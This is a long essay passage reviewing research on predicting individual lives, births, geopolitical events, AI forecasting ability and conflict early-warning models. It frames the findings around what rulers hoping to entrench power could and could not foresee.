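Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They focused on children whose grades had been much better or worse than the best model predicted.

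Prediction error can be divided into irreducible error and learning error. Suppose four children have identical records and grade averages of 2, 2, 4 and 4. The best prediction from those records is 3 for every child, which gives an average squared error of 1. This error is irreducible because no model using only those records could do better. A model that predicted 3.5 for every child would have an average squared error of 1.25. The extra 0.25 is learning error, which a better method or more examples could remove.

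Better data can shrink "irreducible" error, so total monitoring might reduce it. How much it would help depends on where the error comes from.

One source of error is events that happen after the forecast. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.06 for a girl called Bella, but her average was 1.50. Her father had died unexpectedly after the last data were collected, and her mother had become depressed. Charles, who attended school online, got 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15 because he spent that term in the basement, where he often played video games. No record made at age nine could have included either event, so total monitoring would not have corrected the six-year forecast. But it would have let the forecaster update on the day Bella's father died, and a camera would have shown almost immediately that Charles was playing video games. A ruler who can keep updating is in a much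 better position than the Challenge teams were, provided that threats develop slowly enough.

Another source of prediction error is facts the researchers could have measured but didn't. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school, her grandparents took in Lola and her mother, and an aunt later gave her mother a job. Lola's grade average was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. Phone and location records would reveal most of these relationships. But the interviews did not find a short list of missing facts that would have greatly improved the predictions overall, because each family's circumstances were different. For example, one landlord had built a home gym for a boy who loved fitness.

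Recording all such facts would increase learning error unless the number of people also grew enormously, and a ruler can add cameras much more easily than citizens. With 12,942 yes-or-no facts, there are 2^12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived, so almost nobody would have an exact match to learn from. Even a fairly simple model of 1,000 facts, with one term for each fact and one for each pair of facts, has 500,500 numbers to estimate.

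The last source of error is coarse measurement. When Hennessey was nine, a survey asked how close she felt to her mother, and she chose the lowest answer, "not very close". A child whose relationship with her mother was merely cold could have given the same answer, but Hennessey and her mother physically fought, and her mother sometimes called the police. Her average was 1.25, compared with a predicted 2.71. Microphones would have picked up the difference, so total monitoring would probably help most with this kind of error. The model would still have had to estimate how much the fights affected her.

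### Predicting births from a whole country's records

A contest in the Netherlands partly answers Salganik's question about adding more people. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to try to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One version of the contest used a detailed survey, and the other used government registers of the whole population's income, jobs, education, housing and family networks, often going back to the mid-1990s.

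The organisers scored the models by F1, which combines the share of new parents a model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Data | People used for training | Simple demographic model | Stated intentions alone | Best model | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | About 4 million | 0.19 | Not available | 0.59 | 0.88 to 0.96 |
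| Survey | 987 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

The best register model found 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it picked out had one. The best survey model found 66%, and 91% of the people it picked out had a child. Births were more common in the survey group, which makes it easier to get a high F1 score. After Sivak and colleagues corrected for this, the survey model's F1 score was between 0.63 and 0.68, still higher than the register model's.

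Asking people whether they planned to have a child was more useful for prediction than decades of official records. Only 38% of the survey models beat a model that used only stated intentions, and the two that the researchers retrained without intentions predicted much less accurately. Rulers can't rely on asking officers whether they intend to mutiny, since the disloyal ones would lie. They would have to infer intentions from private conversations, which the Dutch registers did not contain. The teams also had no access to medical treatment records, so the contest tested far less than total monitoring.

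Training the register model on more than about 100,000 people improved it little. This suggests, in answer to Salganik's question, that adding millions more would hardly help with data of this kind.

Sivak and colleagues estimated the ceiling by simulating people who knew whether they wanted a child and always acted accordingly. Chance affected only how long it took to conceive, whether a pregnancy was lost and whether contraception failed. The range in the table reflects uncertainty about how many births result from failed contraception. The true ceiling may be lower, because real people change their minds and separate from their partners. It could be higher if medical data could predict some of what the simulation treats as chance.

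Xu and colleagues point out that a large gap between the ceiling and the best current score suggests predictions can improve. Here the gap is large, but the teams' results suggest that better methods alone would not close it. Different approaches reached similar scores, combining them did not help, and the five best register models all missed the same 21% of new parents. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model did raise F1, from 0.63 to 0.68, among people with both kinds of data. A ruler might gain more by linking different kinds of records than by collecting more of the same kind.

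### AI simulations of individuals and populations

AI researchers have also treated a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model processes a sentence as a sequence of words. The best-known example is life2vec, which learned from the records of more than 6 million Danes. *ASCENDgpt* (2025), a paper on predicting heart disease, reports that life2vec scored 0.41 at predicting early death, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the Dutch contest, a version of life2vec and a language model that had learned from life histories each had an F1 of 0.57. The winner, a more conventional method that combined many decision trees, scored 0.59.

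Language models may help more when data are scarce, because their training text already contains general information about the world. For example, an apprenticeship often leads to a vocational certificate, and a model trained on a wide range of text doesn't need thousands of life histories to learn this. Turning records into text also has a practical advantage. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) does this to handle official codes that are inconsistent or have a very large number of categories.

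In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a long-running German survey. They cut off each test history at a random point and had the model predict what came next and at what age.

| Model | Correct type of event | Correct type and age |
|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% |
| Best conventional model | 58.2% | 15.0% |
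| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 52.9% | 8.6% |

Most of the improvement was in timing. LifeSentence was only slightly better than the best conventional model at predicting the type of event, but more than twice as likely to get both the type and the age right. When the next event was death, it predicted death 29.8% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the next-best model. When it missed a death, it nearly always predicted a medical diagnosis instead.

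LifeSentence can also simulate the rest of a person's recorded life, which lasted another 23 years on average. Turning a simulated list of events into the real one took about eight changes. The simulated population was more realistic than the simulated individuals. Ages at marriage, childbirth and death closely followed the real pattern, and simulated women often moved to part-time work after having a child, as real women do.

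A ruler could use such a population to plan schools or pensions. Liu and colleagues also describe their model as a tool for exploring "what-if" questions, but the Lucas critique applies to any new policy a ruler tested this way.

Another of their tests is closer to surveillance. They inserted one event from elsewhere in the data into each life history, and the model identified it 93.9% of the time. It did best with events that follow a strict order, such as military service, and worst with marriages and divorces. But every history contained a false event, so the test didn't measure how often the model would flag a history with nothing wrong in it, which a security service would also need to know.

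### Which predictions a ruler needs

A ruler who wants to know how many people will do something often doesn't need to predict individual lives. About 15% of the Dutch register population had a child within the three years. If the rate stayed the same and people decided independently, a random group of 10,000 would include about 1,500 new parents, usually within 70. Similarly, Martin and colleagues cite an earlier model of how far tweets spread whose predictions were almost perfectly correct on average, although it explained only about a third of the variation among individual tweets.

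Averages are less reliable when people copy each other, as they did in the music experiment. One person's choice then affects many others, so individual surprises add up instead of cancelling out. Birth rates and pension costs should therefore be easier to forecast than protests or bank runs, even for a ruler with equally good data on all of them.

Rulers can also use weak predictions to choose whom to watch or dismiss. Suppose they rate the loyalty of 10,000 officers as accurately as the best Challenge team predicted grades, and dismiss the tenth with the lowest ratings. If loyalty and the ratings follow bell curves, about 280 of the 1,000 dismissed officers would be among the least loyal tenth, compared with about 180 if the ratings had an R² of 0.05 and about 100 if the officers were chosen at random. Even the most accurate of these methods would leave about 720 of the least loyal officers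 in place, so it would be more useful to a ruler trying to reduce disloyalty across the army than to one who feared a single determined group.

Finding a few plotters is much harder. With the error rates of the best Dutch register model, a search for 100 plotters among 10 million people would flag 64 of them along with about 900,000 innocent people. Real results could be even worse, because the Dutch model was trained on roughly 600,000 people who had had children, while a ruler may have data on only a few dozen past plotters. Plotters also have more reason to hide their plans from the government than parents have to hide a birth.

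These results mainly cast doubt on identifying future traitors from their background years in advance. They are much less relevant to catching people who are already plotting and leaving evidence of it. A ruler with good monitoring could wait for that evidence, and would need background predictions mainly to decide where to look first.

Choosing a successor does require predicting a single life. The twelve rulers would have to judge how someone would behave for decades in a job that very few people have ever held. The Challenge teams, by contrast, had 2,121 examples of teenagers' grades to learn from and looked only six years ahead. If the rulers misjudge a general, they can dismiss him at the first sign of trouble, but a successor who already controls the army would be much harder to remove.

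## Forecasting tournaments, from next month to 25 years ahead

Rulers also need to foresee events such as strikes, wars and a rival's new weapon. Researchers test this ability by asking many people the same questions and scoring the answers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing political experts this way in the 1980s. The experts struggled to beat educated outsiders, and to beat simple base rates on changes of leader, policy and the economy. Some reviewers of his 2005 book reported that the experts did no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees, but Tetlock and colleagues say the study never showed that. From 2011, Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered thousands of volunteers in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. They found that a few volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, stayed among the most accurate year after year. Selecting superforecasters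 improves short-range accuracy by roughly 25 to 40%, while training ordinary forecasters improves it by about 10%.

### AI against the best human forecasters

The main contest between AI and superforecasters is ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting sites, whose prices or average forecasts serve as the crowd's probability. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would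 produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human scores were two years old. Its *Not So Fast* says the superforecasters worked largely alone in July 2024 and had little chance to update their answers, although discussion and updating are essential to their normal method. The AI systems also answered later questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical estimate of each set's difficulty. The institute concedes that this estimate becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

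Good Judgment's other objection is that entrants can copy the market price, which ForecastBench shows them. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score an entrant would get by submitting the price unchanged. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse. None did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, although Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came close.

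| Forecaster | Score on market questions (100 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Anyone who always answers 50% | 50 |
| Standard AI models that don't see the price | 51.5 |
| Standard AI models that see the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

This shows how much forecasters gain from other people's judgment, but not that the superforecasters are better than the best AI, since they saw the prices too. The twelve rulers in the earlier examples would lose much of that help on the questions they care about most, because few people would openly bet on a mutiny in a country that punishes disloyalty. However, the standard models in the table were much weaker than the best systems, and nobody has published the best systems' scores without the price.

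The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest that avoids some of these problems. Each season, it recruits ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, and hides their forecasts from the AI systems, or "bots". The professionals have three days for each question and can discuss it together. In December, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals had beaten a team of the ten best bots that summer by an average of 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935).

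When the event in a yes-or-no question happens, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the professionals'. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, equivalent to giving such an event a 41% chance when the professionals gave it 50%. The summer 2026 average of −0.26 corresponds to 49.9% against 50%. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12, so adding more AI forecasters doesn't help if most of them are worse.

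Other evidence also suggests the gap has nearly closed. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), when bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition, which they entered alongside human forecasters. A start-up founder told Alexander (2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*) that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Such stories are weaker evidence, because founders whose AI lost money have less reason to talk about it.

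### What the contests leave out

All of these results concern the near future. The bots and professionals in the spring 2026 contest predicted how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. Metaculus scored forecasts on 297 questions, all of which had answers within about five months. No contest this short can show whether an AI could predict a revolt in 2050.

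The contests also include few questions about what would happen if a government chose a different policy, and a ruler needs those answers to decide between policies. The ForecastBench questions behind the parity result ask for the probability of a stated event, such as whether a price will rise. A ruler may need to know how large a strike could become, as well as whether one will happen. Forecasts of such open-ended quantities can go wrong in ways that yes-or-no questions don't reveal.

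### When fast growth breaks

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found a kind of forecast that gets worse as AI models become more capable. They ranked up to 30 models by a combined score on standard AI tests and compared this ranking with how well the models forecast quantities. A correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable of two models was always the better forecaster, and −1 that it was always the worse one.

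Their first test, ForecastBench-Sim, used Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival empires. AI players started a game, and the researchers paused it partway through and gave a forecasting model a written report on the state of the world. The model then had to forecast quantities such as an empire's treasury, territory and population. For each quantity, it gave a middle estimate, two lower numbers and two higher ones. The true value was supposed to have a 10% chance of falling below the lowest number and a 10% chance of falling above the highest.

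More capable models gave better forecasts at the shortest horizon and worse ones at the longest. Merrill and colleagues suspected that the cause was accelerating growth that suddenly breaks. To check, they simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down and, for comparison, series that rose linearly before a similar fall. The more capable models did worse on the epidemics and better on the linear series.

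| What the models forecast | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Freeciv, shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| Freeciv, longest horizon | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics, exponential growth and then a fall | −0.62 |
| Simulated series, straight-line growth and then a fall | +0.61 |
| Covid cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 American cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations, one to four years ahead | −0.59 |
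| Measles in American states, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles in American states, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

The problem was in the highest of the five numbers. Suppose 1,000 people a day are catching a disease, and two models forecast the daily number six months from now. A cautious model's highest number is 20,000. A more capable model detects the exponential growth and extends it, so its highest number is a million. The scoring rule's penalty for the highest number is 0.1 points for each case it is too high and 0.9 points for each case it is too low.

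If a lockdown cuts the disease to 500 cases a day, the cautious model loses 1,950 points and the capable one 99,950. If cases reach 800,000 a day, the cautious model loses 702,000 points and the capable one only 20,000. The capable model's forecast is therefore better on average only if the chance that this growth continues is more than about 13%. The capable model underestimates how often growth ends. The models' lowest numbers changed much less with capability.

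The problem didn't show up on yes-or-no questions about the same Freeciv worlds, where more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. If the question is whether there will be more than 1,000 cases a day, a model gets no extra penalty for predicting that there might be a million.

Like greater size, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant can make the problem worse. Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 3.1, each before and after this training. For simulated epidemics that crashed, greater size and the training both increased the error at the longest horizon. The training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of these epidemics for the smaller model and in 63% for the larger one.

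### Whether it helps to name the subject

In most of these tests the models were given only a list of numbers. A capable model should do better if told that the numbers are house prices from just before a famous crash. Telling the models the country and starting date of the Covid figures reversed the correlation, from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the subject also moved the correlation for house prices above zero. It reduced the problem for measles and the simulated epidemics, but made no difference for hyperinflation.

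The models had the relevant information. When Merrill and colleagues asked directly about the hyperinflations, the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but it still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. A general warning that the trend might not continue didn't improve the forecasts for Covid or hyperinflation.

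The three researchers chose the Covid, housing and inflation data because they knew the growth trends had broken, so those tests can't show how often the problem arises in practice. The measles data are better evidence because they cover every usable season from 1928 to 1962, but the correlation at 20 weeks could plausibly be anywhere from −0.69 to −0.03. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no clear effect. The models also didn't have the news searches and teams of forecasters that the best tournament systems use, and newer models now exist.

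Many threats to a ruler, including bank runs and protests, grow like epidemics. If an adviser's upper estimate of a threat is too high, the ruler wastes money on unnecessary troops. That may be tolerable, because a ruler whose adviser underestimates the threat could lose power. In the measles data, the more capable models' high estimates came closer to the real peaks of severe outbreaks. These models were also better at forecasting two weeks ahead, which a ruler needs for detect-and-respond control.

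### Forecasts that take 25 years to score

Many old predictions about the distant future exist, but they are little use for measuring accuracy. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, reviewed them and found that they were often too vague to judge and rarely included probabilities. Even when a prediction was clear and came true, it was hard to tell whether it had been difficult to make. For example, someone who correctly predicted in 1970 that computers would get cheaper may only have been extending an obvious trend.

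Muehlhauser encouraged Tetlock to publish a rare exception, a set of forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that became possible to score in 2022. In both years, forecasters gave the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. Four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were experts on nuclear weapons. Nine of the 1997 forecasters were experts on borders or secession.

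Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues measured how well the forecasters ranked the possibilities in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. The ranking score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that went nuclear than to a randomly chosen country that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| | Nuclear weapons | Border changes and secessions |
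|---|---|---|
| Events that happened within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Experts' ranking score at 5 years | 0.98 | about 0.86 |
| Experts' ranking score at 25 years | 0.97 | about 0.75 |
| Non-experts' ranking score at 5 years | 0.93 | about 0.86 |
| Non-experts' ranking score at 25 years | 0.89 | about 0.75 |

The nuclear experts forecast almost as accurately 25 years ahead as five. On average, they gave Pakistan, North Korea and India a 71 to 75% chance of openly becoming nuclear powers within 25 years, and all three did. They gave Taiwan 1% and Japan 5%. Their largest error was giving Iran a 52% chance.

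Brier scores, for which lower is better, also worsened over longer periods. The nuclear experts' average error rose from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25, and a straight line fitted to the scores puts it at about 0.03 at ten years. On borders, the error rose from roughly 0.06 at five years to 0.08 at ten and 0.15 at 25. Somebody who knew only the true share of borders that would change, and gave that probability every time, would have scored 0.17 at 25 years. At that range, therefore, the forecasters' knowledge of particular borders added little accuracy, and the experts did no better than anyone else.

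### How much the nuclear result shows

The nuclear result depends on three countries, and one of them, India, had already exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance. But the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country and had to use a coarse scale. The experts still did better than the non-experts when the researchers counted only the three countries that acquired nuclear weapons.

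The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that forecasts work better where events have regular causes. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and getting them takes years, but borders change for many local reasons. Treisman added that the distant future can be easier to predict than the near future, and gave the effect of economic development on democracy as an example. Rulers might likewise foresee that growing wealth will make their country harder to control, but not in which decade.

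Another commentator, Etel Solingen, thought the non-experts had relied too much on the theory that countries with dangerous neighbours will want a bomb. For example, they gave Saudi Arabia a 14% chance, compared with the experts' 6%. The experts seem to have paid more attention to politics inside each country and to the power of sanctions. An AI could learn such lessons from the same books as the experts, though it would have few real cases to test them on.

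Good long-range scores are also hard to trust because they may reflect luck. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, and the non-experts gave it 13%. No war happened, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a war had broken out in that period, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 over the two horizons combined. We observe only one outcome, so nobody knows whether the experts had better judgment or were lucky.

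The twelve rulers would face the same difficulty with their advisers. As long as the regime survives, the adviser who always rates the danger of collapse lowest will have the best record on that question. The rulers may promote that adviser for decades and find out too late that the danger was real. They could score their advisers on smaller, more frequent events, such as local mutinies, but skill at predicting those may not carry over to predicting the collapse of a regime.

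### What would happen if

The political scientist Paul Poast questioned whether researchers should score simple forecasts at all. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, he argued that a good theory of politics predicts that something will happen under certain conditions. In 1990 John Mearsheimer, a leading scholar of international relations, predicted that Europe would return to the wars of its past, but he assumed that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, and the powers of western and central Europe stayed at peace with one another. Poast still considers the forecast quite accurate, which is generous, because nobody can know what would have happened without NATO.

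The same difficulty affects the conditional forecasts that rulers need for steering. If they raise taxes, they will never learn whether a revolt would have happened otherwise. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year earlier and found it significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement, but in November 2026 they thought AI was still behind superforecasters on these questions.

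Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show a policy's effect. As with the inspected garrisons, a revolt that follows a tax rise might be caused by the empty treasury that led the rulers to raise taxes. The institute's experts suggested that an AI could deal with this by forecasting every combination of circumstances separately. It could then compare cases with and without a tax rise in which the treasury was equally empty.

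The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 2^10, or 1,024, far too many for a panel of people to work through, though an AI could do it with fairly little compute. But most combinations would be rare, and many may have no historical example. The method also fails if the AI leaves out a circumstance that matters, such as a famine that both emptied the treasury and angered the public.

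Researchers can test such forecasts in Freeciv by reloading a saved game, changing one decision and playing on many times. They can then compare what the decision caused with what the AI predicted. The tests might show how much accuracy an AI loses when it moves from ordinary questions to conditional ones, and from those to questions about causes, although real politics is harder to predict than a game. Alexander knew of at least one company that already sells something like causal forecasts, but nobody has studied how good they are.

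### Forecasting new technology

A group that wanted to rule for centuries would have to foresee inventions that could overthrow it. Popper thought it impossible to predict inventions in any detail. AI is a useful recent test because many people made precise forecasts about it that can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

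Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the seven in September 2026. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters had given only a 5% chance that summer that AI would solve one within the year.

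Todd made the same kind of mistake, even though he was more optimistic than most. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. AI had scored 94% by September. Todd had been unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the fast trend and the slow one.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, overestimated the pace of AI progress, while other forecasters underestimated it. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Most forecasters predicted the pace of social change better than that of technical progress, and were right that AI would not yet have large effects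 on employment or the size of the economy.

These errors are the opposite of the ones that Merrill and colleagues found when they tested capable AI models. The models predicted that fast growth would continue when it was about to end, while most people who forecast AI progress doubted fast growth that did continue. A ruler can't correct both errors with a simple rule, because trusting growth more would fix one and make the other worse. The forecaster needs to know when a particular trend will end, and the trend itself may contain no sign of that.

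Todd's record covers only 18 months and one unusual technology, so it doesn't show that forecasters always underestimate inventions. But one unusual technology might destroy a ruler. If the twelve had used the 2024 survey to decide when to prepare for AI mathematicians, which might break the codes that protect their messages, they would have started decades too late.

### What parity is worth to a ruler

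Matching the best humans at short range is still a large gain, because AI forecasts are much cheaper. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters used to take weeks and cost thousands of dollars for a single problem. The twelve rulers could never have hired enough of them to forecast the mood of 1,000 garrisons every Monday, which is 52,000 forecasts a year, but AI systems could do it. The AI forecasts would probably be less accurate than in the tournaments, because officers would hide things from the systems and there would be no market prices to start from.

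At 25 years, an AI that matched human forecasters would be more useful against some threats than others. If it matched the nuclear experts, the rulers using it would have a good idea, decades ahead, of which countries might build a bomb. That would suit the dominant institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, whose main worry is other people's weapons. It would be less useful to twelve people trying to hold a country together, because secession is one of their main dangers and the best human forecasters predicted it only slightly better than base rates did.

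AI may become better than any human at long-range forecasts, but it would be hard to find out. Forecasts about next month give an AI developer thousands of results a year to learn from, while a 25-year forecast made today won't have a result until 2051. Games like Freeciv provide faster feedback, as would tests on past events if the AI hadn't already read how they turned out. Neither would prove that the AI could predict a society it was itself changing.

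A ruler can replace some long-range forecasts with regularly updated short-range ones, but not for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as choosing an heir or setting the goals of the AI systems that will run the army.

Those decisions would have to hold up for much longer than 25 years. When Tetlock and colleagues extrapolated the trend in their scores, the border forecasts became no better than chance after just over 50 years, while the nuclear experts' forecasts were still better than chance after a hundred. The extrapolation is very uncertain because it rests on scores at only three horizons. Even if it is right, a hundred years is a tenth of the thousand that the twelve would like to rule.

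## Early-warning models for protests, coups and war

Forecasting tournaments cover only the questions that somebody thinks to ask. A ruler also needs warning of unexpected trouble in every province and garrison, week after week. Political scientists build early-warning models to provide such routine warnings, mostly for governments and aid agencies that want to prevent wars.

### How an early-warning model works

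A recent model of roadblocks in Bolivia has all the usual parts of an early-warning model. Protesters there often block main roads, and a month of continuous roadblocks costs the country an estimated 4% of its GDP. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti, 2026) forecasts these roadblocks over a time window of one to seven days ahead. It uses event data, a dated record of what has happened, from the national highway authority, which listed the days when a social conflict disrupted any of six major routes. The predictors are the season, the day of the week and the wording of about 387,000 news items. The model gives a probability for each day, and anyone using it would have to set a threshold above which it raises an alarm.

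They tested the model on 1,762 days, each time training it only on earlier days. It scored 0.68 a day ahead and 0.58 a week ahead on the ranking score that Tetlock and colleagues used for nuclear weapons, where guessing scores 0.5. A simple model that used only the dates of past roadblocks scored 0.70 and 0.61, although its probabilities were less reliable. Adding the news to the seasonal pattern improved the Brier score for next-day forecasts from 0.247 to 0.220. But roadblocks occurred on about 40% of days, so always forecasting 40% would have scored 0.24.

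The table shows what two thresholds would mean over 100 days, 40 of them with roadblocks.

| Raise an alarm above | Alarms | Roadblock days caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 61 | 31 | 30 |
| 60% | 12 | 8 | 4 |

A haulage company might choose the higher threshold because rerouting lorries is expensive, while police with officers to spare might choose the lower one. About half the alarms at the lower threshold are right, compared with the 40% that would be right if alarms were raised on randomly chosen days. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti picked the 39% threshold after seeing the results, so it would probably do slightly worse in live use.

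### Two years ahead

The Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers funded by the CIA, tried to look much further ahead. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, describes the model the group had developed by 2010. The researchers counted 141 episodes of civil war, mass killing by governments, state collapse or sudden moves from democracy towards dictatorship between 1955 and 2003, or about one per country every 50 years.

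To find warning signs, they compared 117 of these countries, as they were two years before the trouble began, with stable countries in the same region and year. Four predictors were enough: the type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. Adding others, such as ethnic diversity or oil exports, did not improve the forecasts.

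They then ranked the world's countries by risk for each year from 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data to set the weight of each predictor. They counted the riskiest fifth in each year as alarms.

| | Instability began two years later | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 233 |
| No alarm | 3 | 992 |

The model predicted 18 of the 21 onsets of instability, but 93% of its alarms were false. A country with an alarm had a 7% chance of instability, compared with 0.3% for the others. That is useful to an aid agency deciding which countries to study more closely, but much less useful to a government deciding whether to send troops.

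The test was also not fully independent, because Goldstone and colleagues had used data from the same decade to choose the predictors. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues found in *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019) that the model's accuracy peaked in that same decade and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, did not fully explain the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time, which would make it hard to rely on one model for centuries.

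Another problem for the twelve rulers in the earlier examples is that this model can leave out events that would end their rule. It counts a bloodless coup against an elected government as instability, but it doesn't count a peaceful change from dictatorship to democracy, and it may not count a general shooting a dictator and then ruling in the same way.

The model rates full autocracies as very stable. Compared with them, partial democracies with bitterly opposed factions had more than thirty times the odds of instability, and partial autocracies, which allow some real elections or political participation, had about six times the odds. This seems to conflict with Gehlbach and colleagues' argument that a partly honest election can prevent a revolt. But the model shows only a correlation, and rulers already in trouble may be more likely to allow such elections.

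### The hard problem

Recent violence is the best predictor of more violence. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) studied monthly records from more than 190 countries and found 2,112 outbreaks. They counted an outbreak whenever fighting killed someone after a period without deaths.

| Time since the last death | Chance of an outbreak in a given month |
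|---|---|
| Fighting has just stopped | nearly 40% |
| More than two years | 0.5% |
| More than ten years | 0.2% |

Almost 90% of the outbreaks came within two years of the previous fighting. A model that flagged countries with recent violence would therefore look accurate while giving their governments little new information. Mueller and Rauh call the remaining task, forecasting violence in countries that have long been at peace, the "hard problem". At a risk of 0.2% a month, a hundred such countries would together have about one outbreak every five months. Even if a model could pick out countries with ten times that risk, 98% of its monthly alarms would be false.

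Mueller and Rauh tried to solve the problem with more than 4 million newspaper articles. One program sorted the words into topics, and another used a large set of decision trees to combine the topics with each country's history of conflict. The trees tend to split countries first by how long they have been at peace, and then use the news to tell the peaceful ones apart. Some useful signs have nothing to do with violence. For example, coverage of trade and business may shrink before fighting starts. The method predicted some of the hard cases. Forecasts based on the prices of 60 commodities did not, even though economists have shown that such prices affect conflict. A real cause can be a poor predictor if it makes only a small difference to the risk.

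Whether to act on a 2% warning depends on the costs. Suppose a revolt would cost the rulers 100 times as much as sending a battalion, and the battalion would prevent half of all revolts. Sending it is worthwhile when the risk is above 2%, so a good forecast would save a lot of money. If a revolt would cost 1,000 times as much, the threshold falls to 0.2%, the normal risk in a peaceful country. Rulers who feared revolt that much would station troops everywhere and hardly need the forecast.

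A regime that keeps the peace for decades always faces the hard problem, because its own recent history has no outbreaks to train a model on and its officials have no recent practice in recognising one.

### A contest that last year's numbers were winning

ViEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, is a research project that forecasts deaths in armed conflict and runs contests for other forecasters. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that 13 teams had entered 23 models in its latest contest by 23 June 2024. The models forecast deaths for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, before the results were known. Each forecast had to give a range of possible death tolls with their probabilities, because a single number doesn't show the small chance of a very high death toll.

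According to PRIO, a benchmark called Conflictology was leading for both countries and small areas in February 2025. It assumes the coming months will resemble the past year in the same place. Croicu and von der Maase (2025) note in *From newswire to nexus* that most models in the leading contests can't beat it.

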